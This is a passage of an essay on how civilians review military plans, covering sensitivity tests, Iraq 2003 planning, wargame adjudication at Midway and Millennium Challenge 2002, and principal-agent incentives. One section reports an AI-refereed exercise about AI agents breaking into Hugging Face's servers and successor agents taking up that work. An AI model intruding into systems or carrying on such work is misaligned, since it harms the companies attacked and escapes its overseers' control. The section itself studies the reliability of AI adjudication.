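Testing one input at a time is nonetheless the most popular practice in the scientific literature, according to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues found in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that 42 percent of the highly cited papers they reviewed didn't explore the range of inputs properly. Those were scientific papers, which usually face expert reviewers, and the rate for military plans may be higher or lower.

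The range of values tested matters as much as the method. Saltelli gives the example of Yucca Mountain, a proposed American store for radioactive waste, whose safety model contained 286 smaller models. It assumed that water would seep down through the rock very slowly. Researchers then found evidence that could raise the figure for how easily water passed through the rock by a factor of about 10,000. A test that only doubled or halved the old figure would have missed a change that large.

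### The plan for Iraq

The American plan to invade Iraq in 2003 had almost all of these weaknesses, and an unusual amount of its planning is now public. In November 2001 President George W. Bush asked Rumsfeld to prepare for a possible war. Rumsfeld gave the work to General Tommy Franks, who led Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East. Franks divided the war into four phases. Phase III was the defeat of Iraq's army and government, and Phase IV was the period after that.

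*TOP SECRET POLO STEP* (Battle and Blanton, 2007) presents slides from Franks's 2002 briefings, which Central Command released five years later, with a chronology. The slides predate the final plan. One, dated 15 August 2002, lists as key planning assumptions that Iraqi troops would stay in their garrisons and not fight the Americans, and that the State Department would promote a "broad-based, credible provisional government" before the invasion began. The second assumption made another department responsible for meeting a condition of the plan, and the State Department could work hard to promote a government and still not produce one in time.

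The same slide included the false assumption that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The journalist Michael Gordon and the retired general Bernard Trainor, whose book Battle and Blanton quote, point out that the invasion force was far too small to secure the hundreds of suspected weapons sites or to close Iraq's borders. Even if the assumption had been true, the plan could have failed at one of its main aims, because the weapons might have been taken out of the country during the invasion.

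The most detailed account of the postwar planning is *After Saddam* (2008), a study for the Army by Nora Bensahel, Olga Oliker and colleagues at the research organization RAND. They found that the government's planning rested on four optimistic assumptions that nobody seriously challenged:

- The fighting would end decisively and leave the country secure.
- Iraqis would greet the Americans as liberators.
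- The Iraqi ministries would stay intact and keep running the country.
- The Iraqi police and regular army would be able to keep order.

Each assumption had some support at the time. Iraqi exiles told officials to expect a warm welcome, and Central Command thought that local forces had worked well in Afghanistan. But a single event, the sudden collapse of the Iraqi state, could make most of the assumptions false. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the Army's V Corps in the invasion, said afterwards that once the regime had lost its head, "everything below it fell apart". Guards, officials and water plant workers had all gone home.

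In August 2002 Franks warned Bush of "catastrophic success", a victory so fast that it left lawlessness behind. Central Command planned to have surrendering Iraqi units help keep order, but those units largely dispersed in the collapse.

The number of troops already on hand also limited the estimate of how many Phase IV would need. Planners at the land headquarters under Franks calculated how many brigades it would take to keep Iraq secure, but RAND found that they assumed an effective local police force and counted only units available in the region. They never repeated the calculation without the police, or asked how many troops they would need if more units had been available. Their postwar plan also relied on existing Iraqi courts and laws to help keep civil order, but did not list this as an assumption.

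Central Command tested other inputs by preparing versions of the invasion for strong, reduced and no allied support, and for different amounts of warning. Officials also planned in detail for refugees and for shortages of food, water and medicine across a range of scenarios. The humanitarian emergency never came, because the war was quick and left supply networks largely intact. Officials planned much less for the dangers that did arise. *Mission Not Accomplished* (Bensahel, 2006) lists a lack of contingency planning for alternative outcomes among the main failures.

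### Troop numbers

The existing Iraq war plan in 2001 called for more than 380,000 troops, but Rumsfeld wanted far fewer. According to a National Defense University Press history of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, he wanted a very fast operation and a swift handover to Iraqis, with Afghanistan as a model. Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues write in *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War*, a history that the Army commissioned, that faith in American military technology and the expectation that Iraqis would welcome the troops also kept the force small.

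| Date | Troops | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 plan | Over 380,000 | The invasion force |
| December 2001 | 275,000 | The invasion force in Franks's first estimate for Bush |
| April 2002 | 180,000, rising to 250,000 | The force at the start of the war, and later |
| March 2003 | About 140,000 | The initial combat force |
| Forecast for December 2006 | 5,000 | Troops still in Iraq |
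| Actual, December 2006 | About 140,000 | Troops still in Iraq |

The figure for the initial combat force comes from NDU Press, the actual number for 2006 from Salon (2007), and the rest from Battle and Blanton. The forecast comes from a slide on Phase IV. Gulf News' *US planned 2006 Iraq exit* describes the slide as showing American ground forces falling steadily from 270,000 to 5,000 within 45 months of the invasion. Central Command may have meant this as a rough illustration, since the force is labeled "notional" in the slide's title. Senior officials were even more optimistic and intended to have only 30,000 to 40,000 troops in Iraq by the fall of 2003. In January 2007, the month after the slide's end date, Bush said he needed to send another 21,500 troops.

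Historical ratios implied a much larger force. Kosovo had about 20 peacekeepers for every 1,000 inhabitants, a ratio that would have required 500,000 for Iraq's 25 million people. RAND estimated that about 15,000 soldiers were free to respond to disorder in Baghdad, a city of 6.2 million, or 2.4 for every 1,000. A ratio from one small province is a crude guide to a large country, but even half the Kosovo ratio would have required 250,000 troops, more than the United States ever had in Iraq.

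The forces also did not carry out the plan exactly as approved. Under the plan, reinforcements would keep arriving after the fighting until Phase IV met its goals. But when American troops entered Baghdad, Franks and Rumsfeld stopped the deployment of the 1st Cavalry Division and other units without asking the planning staffs. The troop shortage after the invasion was therefore due partly to a fault in the plan and partly to a departure from it.

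### Who questioned what

Civilians asked Franks many questions, mostly about the invasion. Rumsfeld sent a stream of memos and held dozens of briefings. He later went through deployment orders himself, delaying some units and deleting others. Secretary of State Colin Powell called Franks to say he was worried about force levels. Powell also warned Bush that he would be responsible for a country of 25 million people.

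The Joint Chiefs met Bush twice about the plan. At the second meeting, in January 2003, General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, said that reinforcements had to keep flowing, but according to NDU Press none of the chiefs raised specific doubts about Phase IV. When a senator asked Shinseki a month later how many troops the occupation would need, he answered several hundred thousand. Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz told Congress that the estimate was "wildly off the mark" and that he found it hard to imagine keeping the peace could take more troops than winning the war.

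Some of the most probing criticism came from inside the military. Observers at a Central Command exercise in December 2002 noticed that the war plans did not cover the postwar period in detail. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs had a new task force set up to plan for that period, but the one-star general who led it had little influence, and the task force no longer existed by the end of March.

At the land headquarters, Lieutenant Colonel Steven Peterson led a red team, a group assigned to challenge the plan. By mid-February 2003 some of the planners had concluded that the campaign "would produce conditions at odds with meeting the strategic objectives". They expected terrorists to enter Iraq and crime to rise, and they wanted troops to guard the borders and key sites. Their commander, Lieutenant General David McKiernan, kept the combat plan because the Iraqi army was the most immediate threat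 and he didn't have enough forces to deal with both dangers. Nobody on the staff was willing to bring up the combat plan with him again. He did approve a separate postwar plan, whose final draft came out on 12 April, after Baghdad had fallen.

### Three explanations

Perhaps the planners fitted the plan to what Rumsfeld would approve. The falling numbers fit this, and Franks's instructions to his commanders in June 2002 are more direct evidence. According to Battle and Blanton, he told them to concentrate on a version that began the war with very few ground troops, because the administration was impatient. But he also told Rumsfeld and Bush that Phase IV might need 250,000 troops, which they can't have wanted to hear. This claim comes from Franks's memoir, published after the occupation had gone wrong, though the 270,000 on the slide supports it. McKiernan also argued for a larger invasion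 force in December 2002 and largely got it.

Alternatively, the reviewers may have imposed their own view. The optimism about postwar Iraq came from senior civilians, and RAND gives this as one reason why so few officers spoke up. If so, the plan passed because it rested on assumptions its reviewers already held, and the planners didn't need to learn how to win approval. Franks denied that anyone in Washington wrote the plan. By his account, he talked for hours while Bush and Rumsfeld listened and asked questions. But if a Secretary keeps asking why a force is so large, a general can take that as an instruction. An outsider who sees only that the planned force shrank can't tell whether Franks was obeying Rumsfeld or anticipating what he wanted.

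The third explanation is that hardly anyone reviewed the postwar phase. Franks believed Washington should handle what came after the war. Rumsfeld's office left it to Central Command and the Joint Staff to estimate how many troops would be needed then. Military and civilian planners asked the National Security Council for guidance and got none until late March 2003, after the war had begun. By the time most civilian planners got to work in the summer of 2002, Franks had briefed Bush six times. Stephen Hadley, then deputy national security adviser, later said the delay came about because the administration was still trying diplomacy, and visible planning for an occupation would have made the diplomacy look fake.

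More than one of these explanations can be true. The American Interest's *the numbers racket* (2006) argues that the dispute over troop numbers had separate phases before the war, during combat and during the insurgency, and often proceeded separately among soldiers, politicians and the public. Pressure from Rumsfeld probably explains most of the cut in the invasion force. The lack of review better explains why nobody worked out what Phase IV would require without Iraqi police. The evidence that planners shaped the plan to get it approved is weaker, and much of it would look the same if they were following orders. Iraq is therefore strong evidence that a plan can be approved on untested assumptions, but it only weakly supports the claim that planners learn to exploit a review.

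### What the checks can still do

Civilians questioned the plan to defeat Saddam Hussein's army more than any other part of the Iraq plan, and it succeeded in about three weeks. The occupation, whose planning they questioned least, went badly. The Iraqi army was weak, so the questioning may have contributed little to the victory, but the contrast gives little reason to think that the United States would have done better with less review.

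Both checks also take little work. A few officers at one headquarters found serious faults in the plan within weeks. Setting the number of reliable Iraqi policemen to zero and running the troop calculation again would have taken even less. A written list of assumptions gives a reviewer somewhere to start, and without one the same weak points are harder to find.

Sensitivity tests can also be much more demanding. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method, robust decision making, that starts from a proposed plan and searches for the conditions under which it fails. A computer runs the plan through a very large number of combinations of inputs. Analysts look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to address it, and rerun the combinations. The people in charge decide whether the remaining failures are plausible enough to worry about, and whether the safer plan's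 benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They don't have to agree first on how likely each condition is, which helps when nobody knows.

The table of sixteen cases for the island plan is a small version of such a search. The plan works in six of them, and most of the failures combine late permission with a slow port. If the staff adds a second port that can unload 400 soldiers a day, the force arrives on time in every case except the one where permission is three days late and the main port is at its slowest. The Secretary can weigh that improvement against the cost of preparing the second port.

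The second port also helps against mines, although nobody included them in the table. If mines closed the main harbor for four days and the ships could use the second port in the meantime, the last soldiers would land on day 9. But the search didn't identify mines as a risk, and it can't show what would happen if the enemy mined both harbors. A computer can try millions of combinations, but only of the inputs and ranges it is given, and these often come from the staff that wants its plan approved.

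## Wargame results as grounds for approval

An officer who plays the enemy in a wargame, unlike a computer search, can mine the island's harbor even if the planners never thought of mines. Wargames are therefore a good way to find faults in a plan, but they are much worse at showing that it has none, which a reviewer needs to know before counting a win as a reason for approval.

### What a game can show

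If the enemy player mines the harbor and the last soldier lands on day 12, the staff has learned one way the plan might fail and one thing an opponent might try. The reviewer can check both outside the game by asking whether the real enemy owns mines and how quickly the ally could clear them, so the warning is useful even if much of the game was unrealistic.

A win is harder to check, because it means that one group of players, under rules somebody chose, did not find a way to stop the plan. It doesn't give the probability of victory, and playing more games doesn't fix this. If the staff plays the island plan 100 times and wins 60, the 60 percent describes those players and those rules. The real enemy will choose its moves for its own reasons, and nobody knows how often it would choose mines. Phillip Pournelle, a retired Navy commander who designs wargames, told a panel covered by Seapower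 (2023) that a single well-designed game "predicts 'a' future, not 'the' future". *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985), a RAND note, says that free-form games rarely cover a crisis from beginning to end and can't adequately represent all the staffs and systems in a real one.

How far a result can be trusted also depends on what the staff wanted from the game. Officers who play to learn want the enemy player to break the plan. They can stop, put the ships back and try again, because their goal is a list of the plan's weaknesses. If the result is going to the Secretary as a reason to approve the plan, the same officers want to win, and a restart gives them another chance. Becca Wasser, who runs a gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gave a related warning in *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* (Gordon, 2023). She said the Defense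 Department should be cautious about using wargames alone to argue for a concept or a capability, and should always pair them with other research.

### The choices behind a result

Whoever runs a game makes several choices that can decide how it comes out. On the island plan they might look like this:

| Choice | The plan looks sound | The plan looks weak |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The ally opens the port at once | Permission comes three days late |
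| Enemy's orders | Attack the convoy at sea, where the escorts are strong | Mine the harbor before the convoy arrives |
| Adjudication | Clearing the mines takes one day | Clearing the mines takes four days |
| When play stops | On day 8, when the last soldier lands | Two weeks later, when the force is short of fuel |
| Which run the staff reports | The one it won | All of them |

The choices in the middle column are all defensible, since allies do open ports promptly and a game has to end at some point. But a reviewer who sees only the result can't tell whether the staff chose these conditions because they were likely or because they favored the plan.

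Adjudication is the hardest of these choices to inspect. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes the methods in the Naval War College's handbook for wargamers. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine each result. In free adjudication, experts use their own judgment. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the lead adjudicator change or overrule the results. The Prussian games of the 1820s used tables and dice, but by the 1870s many umpires had moved to judgment because the rules were too slow. Rigid rules leave less room for an adjudicator's bias, but they work badly for moves their author never imagined, which an inventive enemy player will make. Judgment works better for such moves, but an outsider will find it harder to check why the adjudicator allowed four days for the mines rather than one.

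### One win in five games

Suppose a weak plan wins 30 percent of the games a staff plays with it. The chance that it loses five games in a row is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, so a staff that plays five times and reports its best game has about an 83 percent chance of reporting a win. The officers needn't think of this as cheating, because they may regard the first four games as practice and may have made small changes each time that they took for improvements.

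The strength of a reported win as evidence depends on how a good plan would have done. Suppose half of all plans are strong and win 70 percent of their games, the other half are weak and win 30 percent, and the reviewer hears only that the plan won.

| Games played, with the best one reported | Chance a strong plan has a win to report | Chance a weak plan has a win to report | Share of winning plans that are strong |
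|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 97% | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 97% | 51% |

If the staff plays ten games and reports only the best one, a reported win is almost worthless as evidence, because nearly every plan wins at least once. The problem is the selective reporting, not the extra games. If the staff plays five games and reports them all, and the reviewer approves plans that won at least three, 84 percent of the approved plans are strong. Five games reported in full are therefore better evidence than a single game, which is better evidence than the best of five. Lucky errors are selected here as they were in the example of a hundred plans, but the staff selects them before the reviewer sees anything.

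The arithmetic treats the games as independent, but real games are not, because players remember the last one. An enemy player who has found the harbor's weakness will probably use it again, which makes a later win for the plan harder and more impressive, unless the staff replaces him or tells him to try something else.

### The Japanese rehearsal for Midway

The most famous story of a revised wargame comes from the Japanese navy. In 1942 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto planned to capture Midway, an American island base in the Pacific, and to destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to defend it. In early May his staff rehearsed the operation aboard the battleship *Yamato*. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, presided.

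*Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan* (1955), by the Japanese naval officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, describes the game. American planes based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers while the carriers' own planes were away bombing the island. Okumiya, an umpire, threw dice under the rules and ruled that the carriers had taken nine hits, which sank *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the nine hits to three, which left *Kaga* sunk and *Akagi* slightly damaged. *Kaga* reappeared in the next part of the games, which covered later operations in the South Pacific. A month later, in the real battle, American planes destroyed *Akagi*, *Kaga* and two other carriers.

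This account is about officers who refused to hear that their plan would fail. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully's *Shattered Sword* (2005) gives good reason to be careful with Fuchida as a witness. It uses Japanese records to show that his best-known claim about the battle was wrong. He had written that the Japanese carriers were minutes from launching a massive strike when the American dive-bombers arrived, which made the defeat look like terrible luck. Parshall and Tully instead trace it to a poor plan and to the navy's habits of thought. They also think the games were a poor test, so the dispute is more about how much of the defeat a single ruling can explain than about whether the rehearsal was sound. Okumiya witnessed that ruling, but he was also the umpire whom Ugaki had overruled, and he published after the war had made his own judgment look wise.

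The battle also gives Ugaki some support. Planes from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly on the morning of 4 June and scored no bomb or torpedo hits, so his figure of three hits from land-based planes was closer to the truth than nine. The planes that sank the carriers came from American carriers, which Yamamoto had not expected to meet so soon. Restoring *Kaga* is also easy to defend, since the staff could hardly rehearse the later operations without it.

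The rehearsal's most useful result was a warning that the carriers were exposed while their planes were away. According to Fuchida, Ugaki saw this and asked how the carrier force would respond if an enemy carrier force appeared on its flank. He got a vague answer and told the officers to give the matter more thought, but the plan changed little. The Naval General Staff in Tokyo had already accepted it in April, so nobody needed a favorable result in the game aboard the *Yamato* to get it approved. Midway is therefore fair evidence that a planner's own chief of staff can change a game's result, but it is weak evidence that planners change results to get a plan past a review.

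### Millennium Challenge 2002

The Americans had a similar case sixty years later, with far better records. Millennium Challenge 2002 ran from 24 July to 15 August of that year under Joint Forces Command, the headquarters then responsible for testing new ways of fighting. The scenario, set in 2007, put an American force, Blue, against a rogue commander in the Persian Gulf, Red. The exercise combined computer simulation with real troops and involved more than 13,500 people. It mainly tested the concept of "rapid decisive operations", the use of better information and closely coordinated forces to win quickly. No contingency plan was awaiting a signature, but the organizers meant to recommend parts of the concept for adoption, so they had a similar reason to want a good result.

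Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. He used couriers and had airfield towers signal to aircraft with lights because he knew Blue could intercept electronic messages. Blue issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July, and Van Riper decided to strike first with missiles, aircraft and boats. *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, by Nate Jones of the Washington Post, reports that the attack destroyed nineteen ships, including the aircraft carrier, in about ten minutes. The organizers paused the game, restored all but four of the ships and resumed play, and Blue won.

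#### Van Riper's charge

Van Riper wrote down his complaints within days, but the Defense Department released no part of his report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), until 2024. He wrote that the control group, which ran the game and ruled on its results, settled on four lost ships by working backward from the minimum number Blue needed to continue the exercise. None of the four was a major warship or an amphibious ship.

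Much more followed, and the restored ships may not have been the worst of it:

- From 29 July the exercise director gave orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. Messages from the control group specified which Red air-defense radars should be switched on for Blue to find and strike, and planned to turn off any that survived.
- The director refused Red's requests to use chemical weapons, which Van Riper considered his most important advantage over a stronger enemy.
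- When Blue found that it could not gather enough force to take four islands, the control group had Red script a surrender on two of them.
- Blue could not locate the Red commander, so the control group scripted his position each day until Blue killed him, on schedule, on 9 August.

The design had favored Blue before play began. The control group did not let Red lay mines or fire missiles during the seventeen days before the start, so Blue's ships sailed into the Gulf unopposed. Blue also fired 67 more missile interceptors than it would have owned in 2007, even if production had run a year ahead of schedule.

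Van Riper graded these problems by how much they damaged the test. He called several minor, including a simulated news channel biased toward Blue, and reserved "very significant" mainly for the scripting and the loss of a "thinking and adaptive" enemy after 29 July. These distinctions make his report more persuasive than a blanket complaint. He stepped down as Red's commander but stayed on as an adviser.

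#### The organizers' reasons

General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, answered the charge at a Pentagon briefing in September (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He agreed that Red had sunk the fleet but blamed the simulation. Real ships were taking part in a landing exercise and had to keep to approved lanes near the coast. The computer moved the simulated ships to match them, so a fleet that would normally have stayed over the horizon appeared just off the enemy's shore. The organizers had also switched off the ships' simulated defenses because they kept shooting at civilian traffic.

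His other reason was that the live forces had the large transport aircraft for only 36 hours. In a war, he said, a commander who found chemicals on a landing zone would wait or go somewhere else, but in the exercise he could do neither. Micah Zenko, who has written a book about red teams, similarly told Nate Jones that a fifth of the forces taking part were real troops on real bases, and that they could not have trained realistically if the fleet had stayed sunk.

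Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result in advance, and some evidence supports him. He sent only two of the four main concepts forward as ready. One he held back was "operational net assessment", an intelligence method meant to help Blue's staff understand the enemy in depth. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiments, said it had plainly failed, because the staff did not see Red's attack coming. An organization that had rigged the whole game to prove its ideas would probably have approved that one.

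#### Who was right

The two sides disagree most about the nineteen ships. Van Riper reported that a retired Navy officer had recalculated the losses after finding that Blue's ships could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft in the simulation. Removing every hit from those missiles saved one ship. But this corrected only one of the faults and didn't move the fleet back over the horizon, where no one knows how many ships would have survived. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history and technology, argues that continuing from such a "victory" would have been stupid, but notes that the official report never gives these faults as the cause of the loss. A month after the game, Kernan was asked whether cruise missiles had done most of the damage, and said he had not had a chance to look into it.

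The reasons for banning chemical weapons also changed. Kernan cited the limited time for the live landings. Van Riper recorded that during the game the control group first told Red that chemical weapons did not fit the commander's character, and later that Blue would need a response too highly classified for the exercise. All three reasons could be true, but a reviewer would want to know which one led to the ban.

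Putting the ships back was reasonable, because a $250 million game that ended on its fourth day would have tested very little else. The problem is what the organizers could claim afterwards. In its introduction to the official *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the U.S. Joint Forces Command called the game the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date. The 752-page report described the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful". Its evidence on how well Blue's staff communicated and planned may be sound, because that depended less on what Red did. The later fighting can't show that rapid decisive operations would beat a capable enemy, because Red's commander was not free to act like one for more than half of the game. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, calls the results "scripted", which is fair for the second half.

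### Adjudicators as players

Ugaki and Kernan's control group each influenced their game more than any player did. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on wargame validity at the Military Operations Research Society, thinks this is normal. As Epstein reports, he traces much of what goes wrong in wargames to "the incorrect assumption that adjudicators are impartial controllers instead of dominant players". A player chooses a move, but the adjudicator decides its effect, and everyone else has to play on from that result. Downes-Martin proposes analyzing the adjudicators' behavior in the same way as the players'.

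An adjudicator can dominate a game without being dishonest. The control group wanted to keep thousands of troops on schedule, and it might have done the same for Red if real ships had depended on Red's fleet. But the effect on a reviewer is the same whether or not the adjudicator is honest. Epstein also reports that the working group considered a game invalid if it looks sound but misleads the person who relies on it, which includes a game that misleads by accident.

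### Running the same referee twice

AI systems can now adjudicate wargames, so researchers can test how much a result depends on the adjudicator alone. This is nearly impossible with human adjudicators, because they remember their first ruling. Epstein ran this test using an AI-refereed exercise about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His October 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed.

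Epstein took 378 player actions from nine games. For each action, the player had stated its odds of success and listed points for and against. The adjudicator used these to set a target, and a roll of a twenty-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls fixed and changed only the adjudicator, so any action that went from success to failure did so because of the ruling. In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll received a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that was free to set its own target, set it at 12 with no bonus, so the same action failed.

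Epstein then had each judge rule on the same actions again:

| Judge | Outcomes that changed when it adjusted the rulebook's number | Outcomes that changed when it ruled freely |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Some of this was bound to happen, since a judge that starts from a fixed number has less room to vary. Replacing one company's model with the other's changed outcomes only about 3 percentage points more often than rerunning the same model did, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference.

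Epstein also tried a panel of four AI judges, which reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. Most of the reversals canceled out, so the number of successes rose by only 8, and a reviewer who looked only at the totals would have missed most of the changes. The judges could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Wide disagreement within the panel did not show which rulings were likely to change either.

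The changes mattered more when a conclusion rested on fewer rulings. The exercise had found that the next generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work in six of nine games. That finding depended on 15 rulings, and the count of six changed every time Epstein reran a judge. Another finding, which rested on 190 rulings, held in all nine games in every run but one, when it held in eight. Military plans often depend on a few events, such as whether a harbor opens, so their wargame results may be more like the first finding.

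These results measure whether the rulings are stable, not whether they are correct. Nobody knows the right ruling for any of the 378 actions, and a rulebook that is wrong about mines will be wrong in the same way every time. The players also followed a script, so they could not react to rulings. All the results came from one scenario, run on software from Epstein's own project. It is also unknown how often human umpires would contradict themselves.

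Even so, the numbers matter because staff can easily rerun an AI referee and report only the result they want. Suppose a plan loses because of one close ruling, and each rerun has a 15 percent chance of reversing it. Five reruns would give the staff a 56 percent chance of at least one reversal. If each rerun had a 5 percent chance, the total would be 23 percent. Epstein's rates are averages over easy and hard rulings, so a close ruling would probably change more often.

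### Standards for wargames

GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) examined the Defense Department's wargaming over fiscal years 2017 to 2021. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the department had taken some steps to ensure quality, but that none of the five military services had standard education or qualifications for the people who run wargames. The department also kept its wargame records in systems that did not share data. GAO was concerned that this hindered collaboration. It would also make it hard for a Secretary's office to tell whether a staff had played a plan once or five times.

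GAO made ten recommendations, including better handling of wargame data and a study of what standard qualifications would cost and achieve. The department agreed with them but did not quickly adopt a common method, at least for the games used to help decide what forces to build. Ambler, Nix and Reese (March 2026) wrote that neither the Marine Corps nor the department had ever codified a formal process for organizing or sequencing those games, although the Marines had run twenty major ones in two years to support a redesign of their force. Games used to test contingency plans are a different kind and may have better or worse rules.

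In *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, the think tank CSIS expects AI to make wargames cheaper and wants designers to be more open about their methods and funding. It also hopes for replication standards, so that others can repeat a game and compare the results. With cheaper games, a staff could give the Secretary a hundred results instead of one, but it could also rerun a game until the plan won and present only that result.

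## Why human planners adapt to the reviewer

Whether a staff would rerun a wargame until its plan won depends on what the officers want and what they expect the reviewer to notice. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal gives a job to an agent, who knows more about the work and doesn't want exactly the same things. A homeowner who hires a builder has this problem, and so does a Secretary who orders a plan.

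### What civilians can afford to check

The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Armed Servants* (2005), treats American civilians as principals and the armed forces as their agents. In his account, officers' obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehavior. An officer who does what civilians want is "working" and one who doesn't is "shirking", though shirking can take a lot of effort. A general who spends weeks preparing an exaggerated estimate of what an unwelcome operation would cost is shirking, because he is using his expertise to make a decision that belongs to civilians.

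As the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains the theory, when monitoring an agent takes more time and money, the monitoring is likely to be less intrusive. The Secretary's office might read the island plan's timetable in an hour but need two weeks to rebuild it from port records. A busy office will usually just read it, and experienced planners know which numbers nobody will recalculate.

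On this theory, officers may understate the risks of an operation they want and overstate the risks of one they dread. The theory describes incentives but doesn't show how often officers act on them. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, write that most generals and admirals take part in civil-military relations every day but have thought little about how civilian control works. Officers like that probably aren't calculating their chances of getting caught, but they can still learn from experience what gets a plan approved.

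### Rewarding the part that shows

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several parts, only some of which the principal can measure. One example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics warn that teachers will neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills that are tested. Some may even cheat, as a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

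A builder illustrates the central result. He divides his time between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't. A house built with no attention to detail is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder will willingly work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how he divides them, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible split and get it. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, however small, the builder earns less for every hour he spends on detail, so he spends none and the house is worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though speed is valuable and easy to measure.

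Planners adapt to the reviewer because getting a plan through review and making it work compete for the same hours. When work on one task makes the other easier, the case for rewarding the measured task, passing review, gets stronger. Some planning work, such as finding a second port, helps with both, but polishing the wording of a slide helps only with review.

A Secretary can't use the equivalent of a flat fee, because that would mean approving every plan, and the review would screen out nothing. Approval is conditional, like the builder's bonus, so the outcome depends on what a plan must do to be approved.

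### Ten hours before the review

Suppose the staff has ten hours left to work on the island plan. Each hour of work on substance, such as finding a second harbor, adds 1 point to the plan's review score, and each hour of work on presentation adds 1.5 points. Only the work on substance makes the plan more likely to work in practice. The last column shows what happens if the Secretary's questions raise the reward for an hour of work on substance to 2 points.

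| Hours of substance | Hours of presentation | Score at 1 point per hour of substance | Score at 2 points per hour of substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

When substance earns 1 point, the highest-scoring plan has no new substance. Raising the pass mark also forces officers to spend less time on substance. If the mark is 12, officers who care more about the war than the slides can spend six hours on substance and still pass. If the Secretary raises it to 14, the same officers have to cut that to two hours.

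Better questions reverse this. The staff can answer "Have you considered losing the port?" with a good slide, but they have to do real work to answer "If the port unloads only 500 soldiers a day, when does the last one land, and how do you know?" Once an hour spent on substance earns 2 points, the plan with the most substance scores highest. Raising the pass mark from 16 to 18 now helps too, because the staff must then spend at least six hours on substance instead of two.

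The extreme results come partly from assuming that every hour of presentation is worth the same, when the first few hours probably matter most. If presentation earns half a point an hour after the first three hours, the staff gets its best score from three hours of presentation and seven of substance, even when substance earns only 1 point an hour. The staff would then still do a lot of real work under a mediocre review. All these numbers are invented, and I know of no public measurement that could replace them.

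### Choosing a story that fits the facts

Presentation also includes how planners interpret facts the reviewer already knows. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) models a persuader who can't change the facts but can offer an explanation of them. The persuader chooses the explanation that helps him most, but it must be one the listener is willing to consider and must fit the facts better than the listener's original explanation.

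In their example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who thinks the same chance of success applied to all five would put the chance for a sixth at 57 percent. The entrepreneur replies that things changed after the second failure and only the last three companies count, which raises the investor's estimate to 80 percent. His story also fits the record better. The chance of seeing exactly this record is 8.3 percent under his story and 1.7 percent under the investor's original view. Yet in the example the original view is correct. The story fits so well because the entrepreneur chose the turning point after seeing the results.

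A staff could do the same with five unloading exercises at the island's port. Suppose the first two ran late, the last three finished on time, and a new port manager arrived in between. The manager may have caused the improvement, but the staff could probably have found some change to credit wherever the good results began. A longer record wouldn't necessarily protect the Secretary, because it gives the staff more points at which to claim that things changed.

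The listener in the model is rather naive: he can't think of rival explanations, doesn't discount a biased source, and doesn't allow for the persuader having seen the results first. A Secretary with independent analysts should do better, although Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that their main results still hold when listeners are more skeptical. Adding a second persuader helps less than one might expect, because competition favors explanations that fit the past too closely. These make the facts look unsurprising, which gives the listener little reason to change his mind.

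### Troop options for Afghanistan

In the fall of 2009, President Barack Obama spent about three months deciding how many more troops to send to Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, offered options of roughly 10,000, 40,000 and 85,000, and recommended 40,000. The Army could not readily supply the largest force, and the smallest would have focused on training Afghan soldiers, so 40,000 looked like the moderate choice.

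The journalist Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010) describes Obama complaining that the military had in effect given him one option. According to Woodward, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs helped develop a 20,000-troop alternative that Vice President Joe Biden favored, but the chairman, Admiral Mike Mullen, resisted sending it to the White House.

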